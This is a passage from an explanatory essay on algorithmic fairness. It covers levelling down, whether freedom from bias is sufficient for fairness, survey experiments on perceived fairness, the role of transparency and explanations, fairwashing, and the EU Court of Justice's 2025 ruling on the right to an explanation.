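Their alternative is to set a minimum standard for every group. A hospital might require the system to detect at least 95% of cancers among both Black and white patients. Making the system worse for white patients would then not help it pass. In a test on a standard data set, this method raised women's rate of favourable decisions to match men's without lowering the men's rate. It reduced overall accuracy more than the usual method did, so someone still has to decide how high the minimum should be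 and how much accuracy to give up for it.

### An objectionable purpose

A system can also treat all groups alike while doing something that nobody should do. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), a satire written as a research paper, makes this point with a fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, that turns elderly people into food. Its algorithm searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, uses photographs to pick out those who look over 60, and sends drones to collect them.

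The paper assesses this algorithm for fairness, accountability and transparency. It defines fairness as a lack of biases that lead to unfair and discriminatory outcomes, and tests for it by race and gender. The first version selects 44.6% of white cisgender men, but only 14.4% of Native American cisgender men and 3.2% of white transgender women. The company's engineers then add data on 3,000 more people. After this change, the selection rates for all 30 combinations of race and gender are between 41% and 57%.

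The rate for white cisgender men stays at 44.6%. The company has made its algorithm "fairer" by killing more of everyone else, which is pure levelling down.

To make the program accountable, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and anyone who does can argue their case to a human operator. Relatives have 30 days after the death to appeal, and if they succeed, the company will sell them another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists every variable behind the decision and the person's score on each. Anyone can also try the model by uploading their photograph to a public website.

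Selecting exactly half of every group would be no improvement on the unequal rates of 41% and 57%. The audit treats each moral problem as a fault in the data or the procedure, so it doesn't address whether the company should be doing this at all. Keyes and colleagues admit in their mock discussion that such an approach ignores whether killing the elderly is "morally obscene in principle".

*Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), a sequel about language models, applies the joke to value alignment. It notes that one society might want to mulch the elderly and another might prefer women or immigrants, and it proposes a model that can adapt to either. Matching a system to people's values does not help if what they want is monstrous.

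Real systems with bad purposes are less extreme. Ragnedda and Ruiu mention punitive welfare policies and forms of surveillance that nobody should have automated. Comparing error rates across groups cannot show whether a policy is one of these.

### Bias under another name

Someone who thinks freedom from bias is sufficient for fairness could reply that all of these systems were biased and that the auditors used the wrong tests.

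This reply works for the health algorithm. Its scores understated Black patients' needs compared with those of white patients, which put Black patients at a systematic and unfair disadvantage. Obermeyer and colleagues called the problem racial bias. The reply also works for the loan officers, and for the hiring tools if the disparities in particular positions turn out to be unjustified.

The argument is less convincing when errors are equal across groups but excessive. In the cancer example, developers who change white patients' ratings to low-risk are treating them worse because of their race, which is arguably wrongful bias. So suppose instead that a hospital buys a system that misses 15% of cancers in every group, although it could have bought one that misses 5% for the same price. Nobody at the hospital bothered to compare them. The misses are random, and the system raises enough false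 alarms to predict the right number of cases in each group, so there is no statistical bias either.

Even though the system favoured no one, a patient whose cancer it missed can complain that the hospital exposed them to a serious and avoidable risk for no good reason. This denied them the reasonable care they were entitled to.

Whether that is unfair or only negligent depends on what "unfair" means. People who reserve the word for comparisons will say it is only negligent, so for them this is not a counterexample. Others disagree, and survey evidence suggests that many people see equal but high error rates as unfair. This disagreement gives us no reason to think that the hospital's system was biased.

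The mulching algorithm selects people by age, so one could call it biased against the elderly. The company could remove that bias by holding a lottery among people of all ages, but the victims would have just as strong a complaint.

A welfare office might use software that cancels a month's benefits whenever someone arrives a minute late for an appointment. The software records every arrival correctly and applies the same rule to everyone, and people in every group are late equally often. The penalty is still far out of proportion to the offence, and most people would call that unfair.

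If bias includes everything that can make a system unfair, even careless errors and disproportionate penalties, then an unbiased system is fair by definition, which doesn't help a developer decide what to check. Some definitions come close to including such errors and penalties. Abeba Birhane's, for example, applies "algorithmic bias" to performance that is unjust or inaccurate.

Such a broad definition could also lead people to look for the wrong problem. If the hospital heard that its cancer system was biased, it would probably compare the results for different groups and find no difference. It might then collect more data on minority patients, when its patients need a system that misses fewer cancers. The welfare office could balance its data perfectly and still impose the same penalty. Balancing the data also would not give people an explanation of the decisions that affect them or stop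 a system from deciding arbitrarily.

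## When people judge an unbiased system unfair

Researchers have studied how people use the word "unfair" by describing AI systems to them and asking for their judgement. The answers are evidence about perceived fairness, or how fair people judge a system to be. They are directly relevant to the descriptive reading of the claim, which says that people see freedom from bias as necessary but not sufficient for fairness. Whether the answers are also relevant to the moral reading is disputed.

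### How researchers measure perceived fairness

Most researchers show people a decision or a description of a system and then ask how fair it is. In *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) reviewed 39 such studies, with more than 25,000 responses. Seven of the studies used a single question with a five- or seven-point scale. Sixteen used questionnaires adapted from ones written for decisions made by people. In three, researchers asked people which of two algorithms they preferred and inferred from the answers what they thought was fair. Nobody had yet validated a detailed scale for algorithms.

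These methods can also pick up attitudes other than perceived fairness. Someone might prefer an algorithm because it seems more useful, or call it fair because they trust the company that made it. Researchers can guard against this by asking about each attitude separately. Participants in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) rated an algorithm's fairness from 0 to 6 and answered separate questions about its objectivity, their trust in it and their support for it.

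Researchers also disagree about what the ratings should cover. Some ask about who gets what, and others about procedural fairness, or how fairly a decision is reached. Starke and colleagues note that some computer scientists use "procedural fairness" only for the choice of facts that an algorithm considers, while social scientists usually include whether the algorithm is consistent and whether someone can reverse its decisions. Two studies of "perceived fairness" may therefore measure different things.

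### Unbiased but not fair

The experiment most relevant to the claim comes from *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020). The researchers surveyed 502 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read that a city was considering a model to decide which defendants charged with non-violent crimes should get bail. Each participant then saw two models, both of which got one thing right at the expense of another.

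Harrison and colleagues varied four properties. They took some of the rates from ProPublica's data on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and used hypothetical rates for the rest.

| Property | Unequal version | Equal version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% for one race, 53% for the other | 61% for both |
| Share of defendants granted bail | 65% and 41% | 53% for both |
| False positive rate | 45% and 24% | 35% for both |
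| Use of race | The model considers race | The model does not consider race |

A false positive here is a defendant who would have turned up for trial but whom the model denies bail. One participant might compare a model with a 35% false positive rate for both races but unequal accuracy to a model with 61% accuracy for both races but unequal false positive rates. The four properties make six such pairs. Each pair had two versions of the survey, one in which the unequal rates put Black defendants at a disadvantage and one in which they put white defendants at a disadvantage. The twelve versions had about 40 participants each and used 24 models in total.

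Participants rated each model's bias and fairness separately. The ratings leaned significantly towards "not biased" for 16 of the 24 models, but towards "fair" for only one. They leaned towards "not fair" for six.

Harrison and colleagues report that 39% of participants rated at least one model as unbiased but not fair. That figure is probably too high, because it counts "somewhat biased" as unbiased and "somewhat fair" as not fair. It therefore includes participants who saw some bias and some fairness in the same model.

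Participants almost never made the opposite judgment, that a model was biased but fair. People therefore seem to treat freedom from bias as necessary but not sufficient for fairness, which matches the claim when it is read as a description of how people judge AI.

Harrison and colleagues explain that some people called a model unbiased but unfair because its false positive rates, though equal for the two races, were high. One participant thought a model was not biased because it wrongly denied bail to Black and white defendants equally often, but found 35% "a high error rate". A patient could make the same complaint about the hospital whose system misses 15% of cancers in every group.

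Uneven errors may also have played a part. According to the paper, "unbiased but not fair" ratings were most common for two models whose false positive rates were higher for white defendants. They made up 42.1% of one model's ratings and 36.6% of the other's. The participant who complained about the 35% rate was describing a different model, the alternative with equal rates.

The paper may have mislabelled the models, or perhaps some people thought that extra mistakes about white defendants were unfair but would not call them bias. One model granted bail to both races equally often but had unequal false positive rates. When the errors were worse for Black defendants, 69% of participants called it mostly or completely biased, compared with 40% when they were worse for white defendants. This difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence.

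A more serious limitation is that every model in the experiment was designed with a flaw. Participants tended to rate one model as unbiased but unfair, although it was correct for 79% of white defendants and only 53% of Black defendants. Anyone who defines bias as group disparity would say that this model was biased and that the participants had failed to notice or did not care. The experiment shows that people who judge a model unbiased may still judge it unfair, but not how they would judge a model with no disparities.

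The one model that people clearly considered fair also had a disparity, granting bail to more Black defendants than white ones, although it did not use race. Of the participants who saw it, 81% rated it mostly or completely fair, compared with 51% when the same rates favoured white defendants.

These ratings may partly reflect a mistaken assumption that race cannot affect a model that does not use it. Most participants seem to have believed this, although other facts about a person can stand in for race. A few suspected that race still had an effect, including one who said it was clearly a factor because the model gave white defendants a better chance of bail.

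### Judges or models

When participants had to choose between two models, 54% to 57% preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, and only 15% to 18% preferred the reverse. Participants also preferred equal false positive rates to equal bail rates, but only when the unequal rates disadvantaged white defendants. In the other nine versions of the survey, participants showed no significant preference and at least 24% favoured each side, so a city that chose its model by majority vote would leave many people unhappy.

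Many participants wanted neither model. Participants significantly preferred a human judge in eight of the twelve versions, with 58% to 81% choosing the judge, and they did not significantly prefer a model in any version. About half of the people who considered both of their models unbiased still preferred a judge. Of the people who saw the model that 81% considered fair, only 44% wanted the city to use a model instead of a judge.

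Of those who preferred a judge, 77% gave the ability to decide case by case as a reason. Several also thought, optimistically, that a judge could ignore race. These respondents wanted more from a fair decision than equal rates, and no adjustment to the rates would have provided it.

Not every study finds this preference for people over algorithms. Starke and colleagues found fourteen studies that compared the two, with conflicting results. In a survey by Natali Helberger and colleagues, 54% of respondents thought AI would make fairer decisions and 33% thought a human would. Another study found that students considered algorithms fairer than people at deciding university admissions.

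The task seems to explain some of the conflict. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes an experiment in which Americans judged people and algorithms about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling. Starke and colleagues report that participants in the same experiment preferred people for tasks that need human skills, such as hiring, because they thought algorithms lacked intuition.

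### People judge by their own results

Harrison's participants judged a system that would never affect them. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave people a personal stake. They told Mechanical Turk workers that the site was testing an algorithm to award its Masters qualification, which gives workers access to tasks that often pay more. Each participant read a description of the algorithm, submitted their worker ID and learned whether they had passed. There was no algorithm, and the researchers chose the results at random, which they revealed at the end.

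The analysis covers 579 people, of whom 292 passed and 287 failed. About half saw an algorithm with nearly equal error rates, between 6.2% and 6.5% for every group. The rest saw one with very unequal rates, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The descriptions also varied in other ways:

- The organisation published many details about the algorithm or none.
- Its own computer scientists built the algorithm, or they did so with other staff, or an outside company did.
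- The algorithm learned from data or followed rules that experts had written.
- Staff reviewed its decisions, or it had the final say.

Participants then answered six questions on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the answers into a fairness rating. People who failed gave ratings 1.03 points lower than people who passed. Unequal error rates lowered ratings by 0.40 points. People who had expected to fail gave ratings about 0.66 points lower, whatever result they got.

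Combining these effects gives the following predicted ratings, where 4 is the middle of the scale.

| Expected result | Actual result | Equal error rates | Unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Pass | Fail | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Fail | Pass | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Fail | Fail | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Among people who expected the same result, those who passed under the biased algorithm gave it higher fairness ratings than those who failed gave the unbiased one. People who expected to fail and did leaned towards calling even the unbiased algorithm unfair.

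Psychologists call this effect outcome favourability, the tendency to see a process as fairer when it benefits us. It need not be simple selfishness, because someone who believes their work is good has some reason to think that an algorithm that fails them is inaccurate, and 426 of the 579 participants had expected to pass. Participants could express this doubt in two of the six questions, which asked whether the process would make mistakes and whether it would lead to great hiring decisions. But the result also affected the ratings of people who had expected to fail, and they had less reason to doubt the algorithm.

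Wang and colleagues tested only one set of unequal error rates, and a larger gap might have lowered the ratings more, so their findings do not show that people care two and a half times as much about their own results as about bias. They also did not say whether the errors were wrongful passes or wrongful fails, so a participant could have thought that the groups with more errors were getting the qualification too easily.

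Transparency made no significant difference overall, but it made the penalty for bias about half a point larger. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect an open process to be fairer and judge it more harshly when it is not. Participants in the "transparent" condition read that the organisation published details but did not see them. Everyone saw the error rates, so even the secretive organisation could not hide its bias. The experiment therefore did not test one of the main purposes of transparency, which is to reveal problems that would otherwise stay hidden.

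Who built the algorithm mattered more. Unequal error rates lowered ratings by about one point more when an outside company had built it than when the organisation's own computer scientists had. Perhaps people were more forgiving of the same bias from their own platform because they assumed the platform had a good reason for it.

### Which inequalities people object to

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, expected the kind of equality people want from a system to depend on the setting. Before their experiment, they registered the predictions that people would want equal false positive or false negative rates when an algorithm predicts crime, and equal accuracy when it predicts skin cancer.

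Each setting had 100 participants. Each question showed ten imaginary people of different races and genders, what two algorithms predicted about them, and what really happened. The two algorithms were always equally accurate overall, and participants had to say which was more discriminatory. After each answer, a program chose the next question to narrow down which of four parity measures best matched the participant's choices, so no one needed more than 20 questions.

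Both predictions were wrong. Demographic parity, which requires an algorithm to flag the same share of every group, matched the choices of 80% of participants in the crime setting and 73% in the cancer setting. Very few participants made choices that matched another measure, and the remaining participants' choices did not clearly match any.

This is surprising, because even an algorithm that makes no mistakes violates demographic parity if the groups have different base rates. One participant wondered afterwards, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?"

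People may have looked only at the predictions because comparing them with the real outcomes was too much work. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by showing the calculated disparities on screen to another 20 people in each setting. Demographic parity still matched the judgments of 17 of the 20 people in the crime setting, but only nine of the 20 in the cancer setting. The paper describes both results as a majority, although nine of 20 is less than half.

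Harrison and colleagues found no such general preference for equal selection rates, and in one version of their survey people preferred equal false positive rates. The results may differ for several reasons. In the earlier experiment, Srivastava and colleagues showed participants ten individuals and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory, while Harrison and colleagues showed bar charts of percentages and asked which algorithm people would rather use. The main test in the earlier experiment also did not include equal false positive rates among its four options, so participants could not choose them over demographic parity.

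A third experiment produced a strong result against equal shares. In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) showed 480 people a fictional school district's rankings of eight students for merit scholarships, with $8,000 for the top student and $1,000 for the last. The students belonged to two groups, either Black and white or, to remove race as a factor, purple and yellow. Participants saw everyone's grades and rated how fair each ranking was.

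The researchers built the rankings around two fairness metrics. One checks whether each group has its proportional share of places, with more weight on the top of the list. The other compares every pair of students from different groups and checks whether one group usually comes out ahead. When there were four students in each group and everyone in one group had better grades than everyone in the other, ranking by grades got the worst possible score on both metrics, but participants still considered it one of the fairest rankings.

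Ratings depended somewhat on which race the ranking favoured. In one version, with six students of one race and two of the other, 92% of participants gave a positive rating to a ranking by grades when it favoured Black students, compared with 70% when it favoured white students. Harrison's participants had also been more comfortable with a disparity in favour of Black defendants, although that difference was not statistically significant.

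The scholarships were merit-based, which probably encouraged participants to look at grades. Alkhathlan and colleagues also told participants that a committee had made the rankings, so the results may not carry over to algorithms. Some participants wanted the committee to consider poverty or other disadvantages, but asked for an explanation of how it had done so.

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested whether people accept an inequality if it seems to reflect a real difference between groups. They described a hospital that wanted a system to detect cancer in patients of two races, A and B. In a typical question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems:

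- 88% accurate for both races
- 83% accurate for both races
- 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B

When the separate models were equally accurate, or when participants had no information about them, participants preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants rated the unequal system fairest on average. They rated it significantly fairer than the compromise at 83%, but its lead over the system that was 88% accurate for both was less certain.

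That lead is odd because, compared with the unequal system, 88% for both races would help patients of Race B and harm nobody. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the separate models as a reference point and judged any departure from it. Participants may also have doubted that a system could do so much better for Race B than a model built specially for that group. In either case, the ratings do not show that people think Race B patients deserve worse care.

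The amount of data also seemed to affect the ratings. When the race with the more accurate model had three or twenty times as much data as the other, the differences between the ratings were not significant. When it had less data than the other, people usually rated the unequal system as significantly fairer. This suggests they were more willing to accept a gap when cancer seemed harder to detect in one group than when the hospital might have collected too few records. Corbett-Davies and Goel similarly distinguish infra-marginality from faults in the data.

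In most of these experiments, many people accepted an inequality if they could see a reason for it, such as better grades or a harder diagnosis. Starke and colleagues describe two further studies of loans in which people thought it fairest to divide money in proportion to how likely each applicant was to repay. Srivastava's results are the main exception. Starke and colleagues suspect that demographic parity did well there because the alternatives are too complicated for most people.

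People can also care more about accuracy than equality. Srivastava and colleagues asked people to choose between three algorithms. The most accurate was correct for 99% of men and 89% of women. The most equal was correct for 86% of both, so it was worse for women as well as men. People gave more weight to accuracy when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted how bad someone's flu would be, and more when it affected jail time than when it set the amount of bail. Mittelstadt and colleagues' objection to levelling down may therefore seem most compelling to the public when someone could lose their life or freedom because of a mistake.

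### Who answered, and about what

These participants do not represent the people whom AI systems judge. In Srivastava's study, 74% of participants were liberal, compared with about a third of Americans. Harrison's participants were mostly white, with too few others to show whether people judge differently when their own race is at a disadvantage. Tong and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists and data science groups. Of the 380 people who began their survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded others who answered too fast or inconsistently. The remaining 85 were mostly young and technically trained.

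Nearly all the evidence also comes from rich Western countries, especially the United States. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* notes that this was still true of the 58 studies in a 2022 version of Starke and colleagues' review. Ideas of fairness differ between cultures, so people in India or Nigeria might give different answers.

Another weakness is the use of hypothetical cases. Someone who reads about a 35% false positive rate during a 14-minute paid survey may react differently from someone jailed for a month because of a false positive. Wang's experiment was more realistic, but its participants stood to lose a qualification rather than their freedom.

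Some conclusions are still fairly secure. Participants were randomly assigned to pass or fail, so the gap of about one point between the two groups was almost certainly an effect of the result itself, at least in that experiment. A survey can also show that some people distinguish "unbiased" from "fair", but it cannot establish what share of the public does, so the exact percentages are much less reliable.

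### Whether perceived fairness is evidence of fairness

Srivastava and colleagues call their work descriptive, but they also argue that the right measure of an algorithm's fairness is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in that setting. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this assumes people are good judges of what is fair. If they are not, a survey can show what people believe about fairness but not whether they are right.

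Outcome favourability strengthens this objection. If two of Wang's participants read the same description and had the same expectations, but one passed and the other failed, their fairness ratings would differ on average by about a point, even though they were judging the same process. Something other than the fairness of the process must be affecting at least one of the ratings.

This does not show which group is mistaken. People who fail may look for faults that are not there, but people who pass have little reason to look for any. A company that surveyed only its successful applicants would probably hear that its hiring system was fair. Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone using feedback to assess a system record each person's result and allow for its effect. That would remove one distortion, but the average rating would still not be a measure of fairness.

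People can also be wrong about how a system works. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) suggests that they judge algorithms by often incomplete or inaccurate mental models of how the algorithms reach decisions. This could explain why some people reject a system that passes every formal test. It could equally explain why others accept a system they would reject if they understood it, like Harrison's participants who thought race could not influence a model that did not have it as an input.

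One reply to the objection is that a system needs people's acceptance whether or not their opinion of it is correct. Starke and colleagues found few studies of what happens when people think an algorithm is unfair, but those few suggest that it can harm the organization using the algorithm. In a survey about university admissions, students who thought an algorithm's decisions were unfair were more willing to protest and thought less of the university. In hiring, people who thought an algorithm treated them unfairly were less attracted to the employer, and in one study they were more likely to consider suing.

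These are practical reasons to care about perceptions, and a cynical employer could respond to them with better publicity. On a deeper version of the reply, acceptance matters in itself, at least for courts and other public bodies. Because these bodies exercise power over people who cannot opt out, they owe those people decisions they can reasonably accept and some say in how officials make them. If most defendants believed a bail algorithm was unfair, and nobody had consulted them or answered their objections, the court would have a legitimacy problem even if the algorithm made no mistakes.

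This is a good argument for consulting people, but it does not show that their acceptance makes a system fair. A majority may be content with a system that wrongs a minority, and people may accept a system only because they have been misled about it. Legitimacy also seems to be a separate requirement from fairness. We can think that an algorithm is fair and still say that a court should not use it without public support, just as a wise law can lack authority if a dictator imposes it.

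Surveys are not a very good way to give people a say. They collect first reactions from people who have heard no arguments, and they usually let respondents choose between systems but not reject having one. Harrison and colleagues advise developers not to settle such questions by polling, but to explain their choices so that experts and the public can debate whether anyone should use the model.

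## Transparency as a part of fairness

Pant and colleagues included transparency among the qualities of a fair AI system, and some of the practitioners they interviewed also saw it as part of fairness. A system is transparent when information is available about how developers built it, how well it performs and why it made its decisions. Keeping this information secret may be unfair in itself, or it may only make it harder to find out whether the system is unfair.

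### What a refused applicant can learn

Suppose a lender uses a simple points system. Everyone starts with 20 points. The lender adds 10 for each missed payment in the last two years and 15 for moving home in the last year, and it refuses anyone with more than 50. An applicant named Maria has missed two payments and has recently moved. She has 55 points, so the lender refuses her.

Disclosure is information about the system as a whole, such as its purpose, its data and its error rates for each group. If the lender published its error rates, Maria might learn that it refuses 15% of reliable borrowers in her group and 3.75% in another. She would then have a reason to suspect unfairness but would still not know why the lender refused her.

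An explanation gives the reasons for one decision. The lender could tell Maria that she would have got the loan with only one missed payment, because her score would have been 45. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. If her bank's mistake caused one of the missed payments, Maria would know what to dispute. But she still wouldn't know whether the lender treats other people the same way.

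Interpretability is a property of the model itself. A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from the facts to a score. The points system is interpretable, while a neural network with millions of parameters usually is not. If Maria had the rules, she could check the sum and question the 15 points for moving, which may disadvantage groups who rent their homes. But an interpretable model doesn't help her if the lender keeps it secret, and publishing every parameter of a neural network wouldn't help anyone understand its decisions.

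### Leventhal's six rules

In 1980, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules people use to judge whether a procedure is fair. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (Morse, Teodorescu and Bart, 2024) uses them to discuss hiring algorithms, but they apply equally well to the lender.

| Rule | What it asks of the lender |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Apply the same standards to everyone, and keep to them over time |
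| Bias suppression | Keep self-interest and prejudice out of the decision |
| Accuracy | Rely on correct and sufficient information |
| Correctability | Give people a way to get mistakes reversed |
| Representativeness | Take account of the concerns of the groups affected |
| Ethicality | Respect basic moral standards, for example by not deceiving applicants |

Bias suppression is one of Leventhal's six rules. Someone who judges by these rules could agree that a lender has no prejudices and still think its procedure unfair because nobody can appeal. This supports the descriptive reading of the claim that freedom from bias is not sufficient for fairness. Leventhal's sense of "bias" is also narrower than most of those used in the AI debate. A lender could keep all self-interest and prejudice out of its decisions and still have different error rates for different groups.

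The list doesn't include transparency, though correctability depends on it. Maria can't get a wrongly recorded payment removed if she doesn't know it counted against her. Later researchers put explanations in a separate category from procedural fairness. Starke and colleagues describe a common division of fairness into four kinds, one of which, "informational fairness", covers whether a system explains its decisions.

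These categories describe how people judge procedures. To find out whether secrecy actually makes a system unfair, we need a moral argument.

### Do decision-makers owe people reasons?

One argument for transparency is that a lender, employer or court that seriously affects someone's life owes that person a reason they can understand and a chance to respond. Withholding these treats the person as an item to sort rather than as someone who can think about how others treat them. On this view, transparency is part of fairness, and an opaque system wrongs people even when its decisions are correct.

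*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on two accounts of why explanations matter, but someone could agree with both and still deny that an unexplained decision is unfair in itself. Tom Tyler's account is about what makes people accept decisions, namely the experience of voice, neutrality, respectful treatment and intelligible explanations. Frederick Schauer's is about the good effects of having to give reasons, which he argues disciplines officials and lets others review what they decide.

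The rival view is that transparency is only a means of finding unfairness. The European consumer organisation BEUC does not take a side, but most of the benefits it lists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) are practical. Explanations help people detect errors and discrimination, and challenge unfair decisions. BEUC also quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who points out that people's other rights often determine what they need to see. For example, people with a right to correct errors need to see the errors, and those with a right against discrimination need to see which factors affected the decision.

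The two views lead to different conclusions when the lender's system is opaque but never makes a mistake. Suppose it refuses Maria because she would default, and the lender gives her no reason. She has a complaint if the lender owes her reasons, but not if transparency is only a means of finding unfairness, because there was none to find.

It is hard to have a clear intuition about this case, partly because Maria could never know that the box was infallible. The answer also seems to depend on the kind of decision. Suppose a court used an equally infallible machine to convict people, and jailed a guilty man without telling him the charge. Most people would call that unfair even though the verdict was correct. A conviction accuses someone of wrongdoing, and it seems wrong to accuse people without letting them respond.

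Fairness may not always require an explanation of each result. The losers of a lottery learn only that someone else's ticket came up, but they can still regard the lottery as fair if they know the rules and can see that the organisers followed them.

The difference between the two views matters in practice when someone proposes a substitute for explanations. A regulator could inspect the lender's system in private and correct its mistakes. If transparency is only a means, this might serve Maria better than an explanation, because an expert who can see every decision will notice more than she can. But if the lender owes Maria reasons, the inspection does not provide them.

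Conversely, a system can be fully transparent and still unjust. The welfare office that cancels a month's benefits when someone arrives a minute late could publish its rule and send everyone a record of their exact arrival time, and the penalty would be just as disproportionate. So transparency is not sufficient for fairness, but this doesn't settle which view is right, since transparency could be one part of fairness among several.

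The case for a duty to give reasons is strongest for courts and public bodies, which can punish people or take away what they live on. It is less clear that a private lender acts unfairly when it correctly refuses a loan without explaining why. But real lenders make mistakes, so under both views Maria has a strong claim to some kind of transparency.

### How explanations change people's judgements

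How an explanation affects perceived fairness depends partly on its style. In 2018, Reuben Binns and colleagues tested several styles, including case-based explanations, which justify a decision by pointing to a similar case in the model's data. For example, the lender might tell Maria that she resembles a past borrower who defaulted. Morse and colleagues report that case-based explanations seemed to hurt perceived fairness the most when participants saw several styles, but that the style made no significant difference when participants saw only one. People may recognise a poor explanation mainly by comparing it with a better one, which real applicants can rarely do.

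In 2019, Jonathan Dodge and colleagues asked about 160 Mechanical Turk workers to judge the fairness of a model that predicts reoffending. Some explanations of its predictions made people more confident that the model was fair. Different styles of explanation were also better at exposing different problems, such as a fault throughout the model or unequal treatment in particular cases.

Information about a system can change people's judgements even if it is false. In *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, Estornell, Zhang and colleagues (2024) told 1,404 online workers that an algorithm had decided whether to hire them to label pictures of dogs by breed, when hiring was in fact random. They described three algorithms and invented an accuracy for each, with either small or large differences between the accuracies.

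| Algorithm | Facts it supposedly used | Accuracy, small differences | Accuracy, large differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performance at labelling images | 88.4% | 73.0% |
| 2 | The same, plus eyesight and age | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| 3 | The same as 2, plus parents' occupation and income | 94.7% | 94.7% |

Workers who got the job were mostly indifferent to which algorithm had chosen them. Rejected workers who saw the accuracy figures strongly preferred Algorithms 2 and 3 to Algorithm 1, although nobody can choose their age or their parents' income. Rejected workers who did not see the figures expressed no significant preference, but their behaviour suggested a preference against Algorithm 3. Each worker could share a $1 bonus with the person who had supposedly chosen the algorithm, and considerably fewer of these workers did so if it was Algorithm 3.

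The accuracy figures therefore seem to have made it more acceptable to judge people by their parents' jobs. That may be reasonable if the information improves predictions, but these workers had no way to check whether it did.

Morse and colleagues found that the wrong information can also reassure people. They asked 575 full-time US workers to imagine applying for a job. Some read about a hiring algorithm that ignored characteristics such as age, gender and race. Others read about one that met demographic parity, one that gave qualified people in every group an equal chance of selection, or one with no stated fairness method. People rated the algorithm that ignored these characteristics as procedurally fairer than the one with no stated method, and this made them more interested in the company. The other two methods did not have this benefit.

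In earlier theoretical work, some of the same researchers had predicted that ignoring these characteristics would do the least to signal procedural fairness. Ignoring them is the easiest method to understand, but it often fails to prevent discrimination because other facts can act as proxies for them.

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research in which clear, individual reasons for a decision made people more likely to consider it fair, whether a person or a machine had made it. Explanations also narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine decisions. By contrast, Wang and colleagues had found no significant overall effect from merely telling people that details were available.

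*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested explanations of a model that the researchers knew to be unfair. It compared three groups totaling about 80 participants. The share who rated the model as fair was highest in the two groups that received the most explanatory information. This is only modest evidence that explanations cause misplaced trust, because answers differed significantly between groups on only one of the four questions about bias and ethics, the one about race.

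Explanations may do more good when they draw attention to bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions. Each person made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers assigned the same criminal histories to Black and white men and women, so criminal history could not explain why participants treated one group more harshly.

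Participants showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than when they decided alone. But the recommendations were balanced by design, and adding the charts made decisions only marginally fairer than the recommendations alone did. The researchers generated the bias levels in the charts at random, so the charts contained no real information about the AI. Any benefit of the charts probably came from reminding people to think about bias.

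### How an explanation can hide unfairness

Making an unfair model look fair is called fairwashing. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2019 how someone could do this with a common method of explaining opaque models, which is to build a simple model that imitates the opaque one and show people the simple model. Several simple models may imitate the original almost equally well, so they wrote a program that searches for one that looks fairer than the original.

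Suppose a lender's opaque model refuses everyone with three or more missed payments, which excludes 100 people in each of two groups, A and B. It also refuses another 50 people in group A because of where they live. The lender tells the public only about the missed-payments rule.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Refused by the real model | 150 (30%) | 100 (20%) |
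| Refused by the published rule | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Decisions on which they agree | 450 (90%) | 500 (100%) |

The published rule matches the model's decisions in 950 of 1,000 cases, so the lender could describe it as a 95% accurate account of how the model works. An auditor who tested only the rule would find that it refuses the same share of both groups. But all 50 mismatches are people in group A whom the lender refused for an undisclosed reason. The auditor could discover this by testing the real decisions, or by checking how well the rule matches them in each group.

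Even a true explanation can mislead. Maria would have got her loan with one fewer missed payment, but she would also have got it if she had not moved home, because her score would then have been 40. The lender can choose which reason to give her. If it mentions only the missed payments, she may never learn about the rule on moving home, which she has more reason to challenge.

### What European law requires

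The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case on this right began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract for €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. It said that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more.

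In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in case C-203/22 that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had said that Dun & Bradstreet should provide its mathematical formula, among other things. The Court of Justice said that a complex formula alone would not be concise and intelligible enough.

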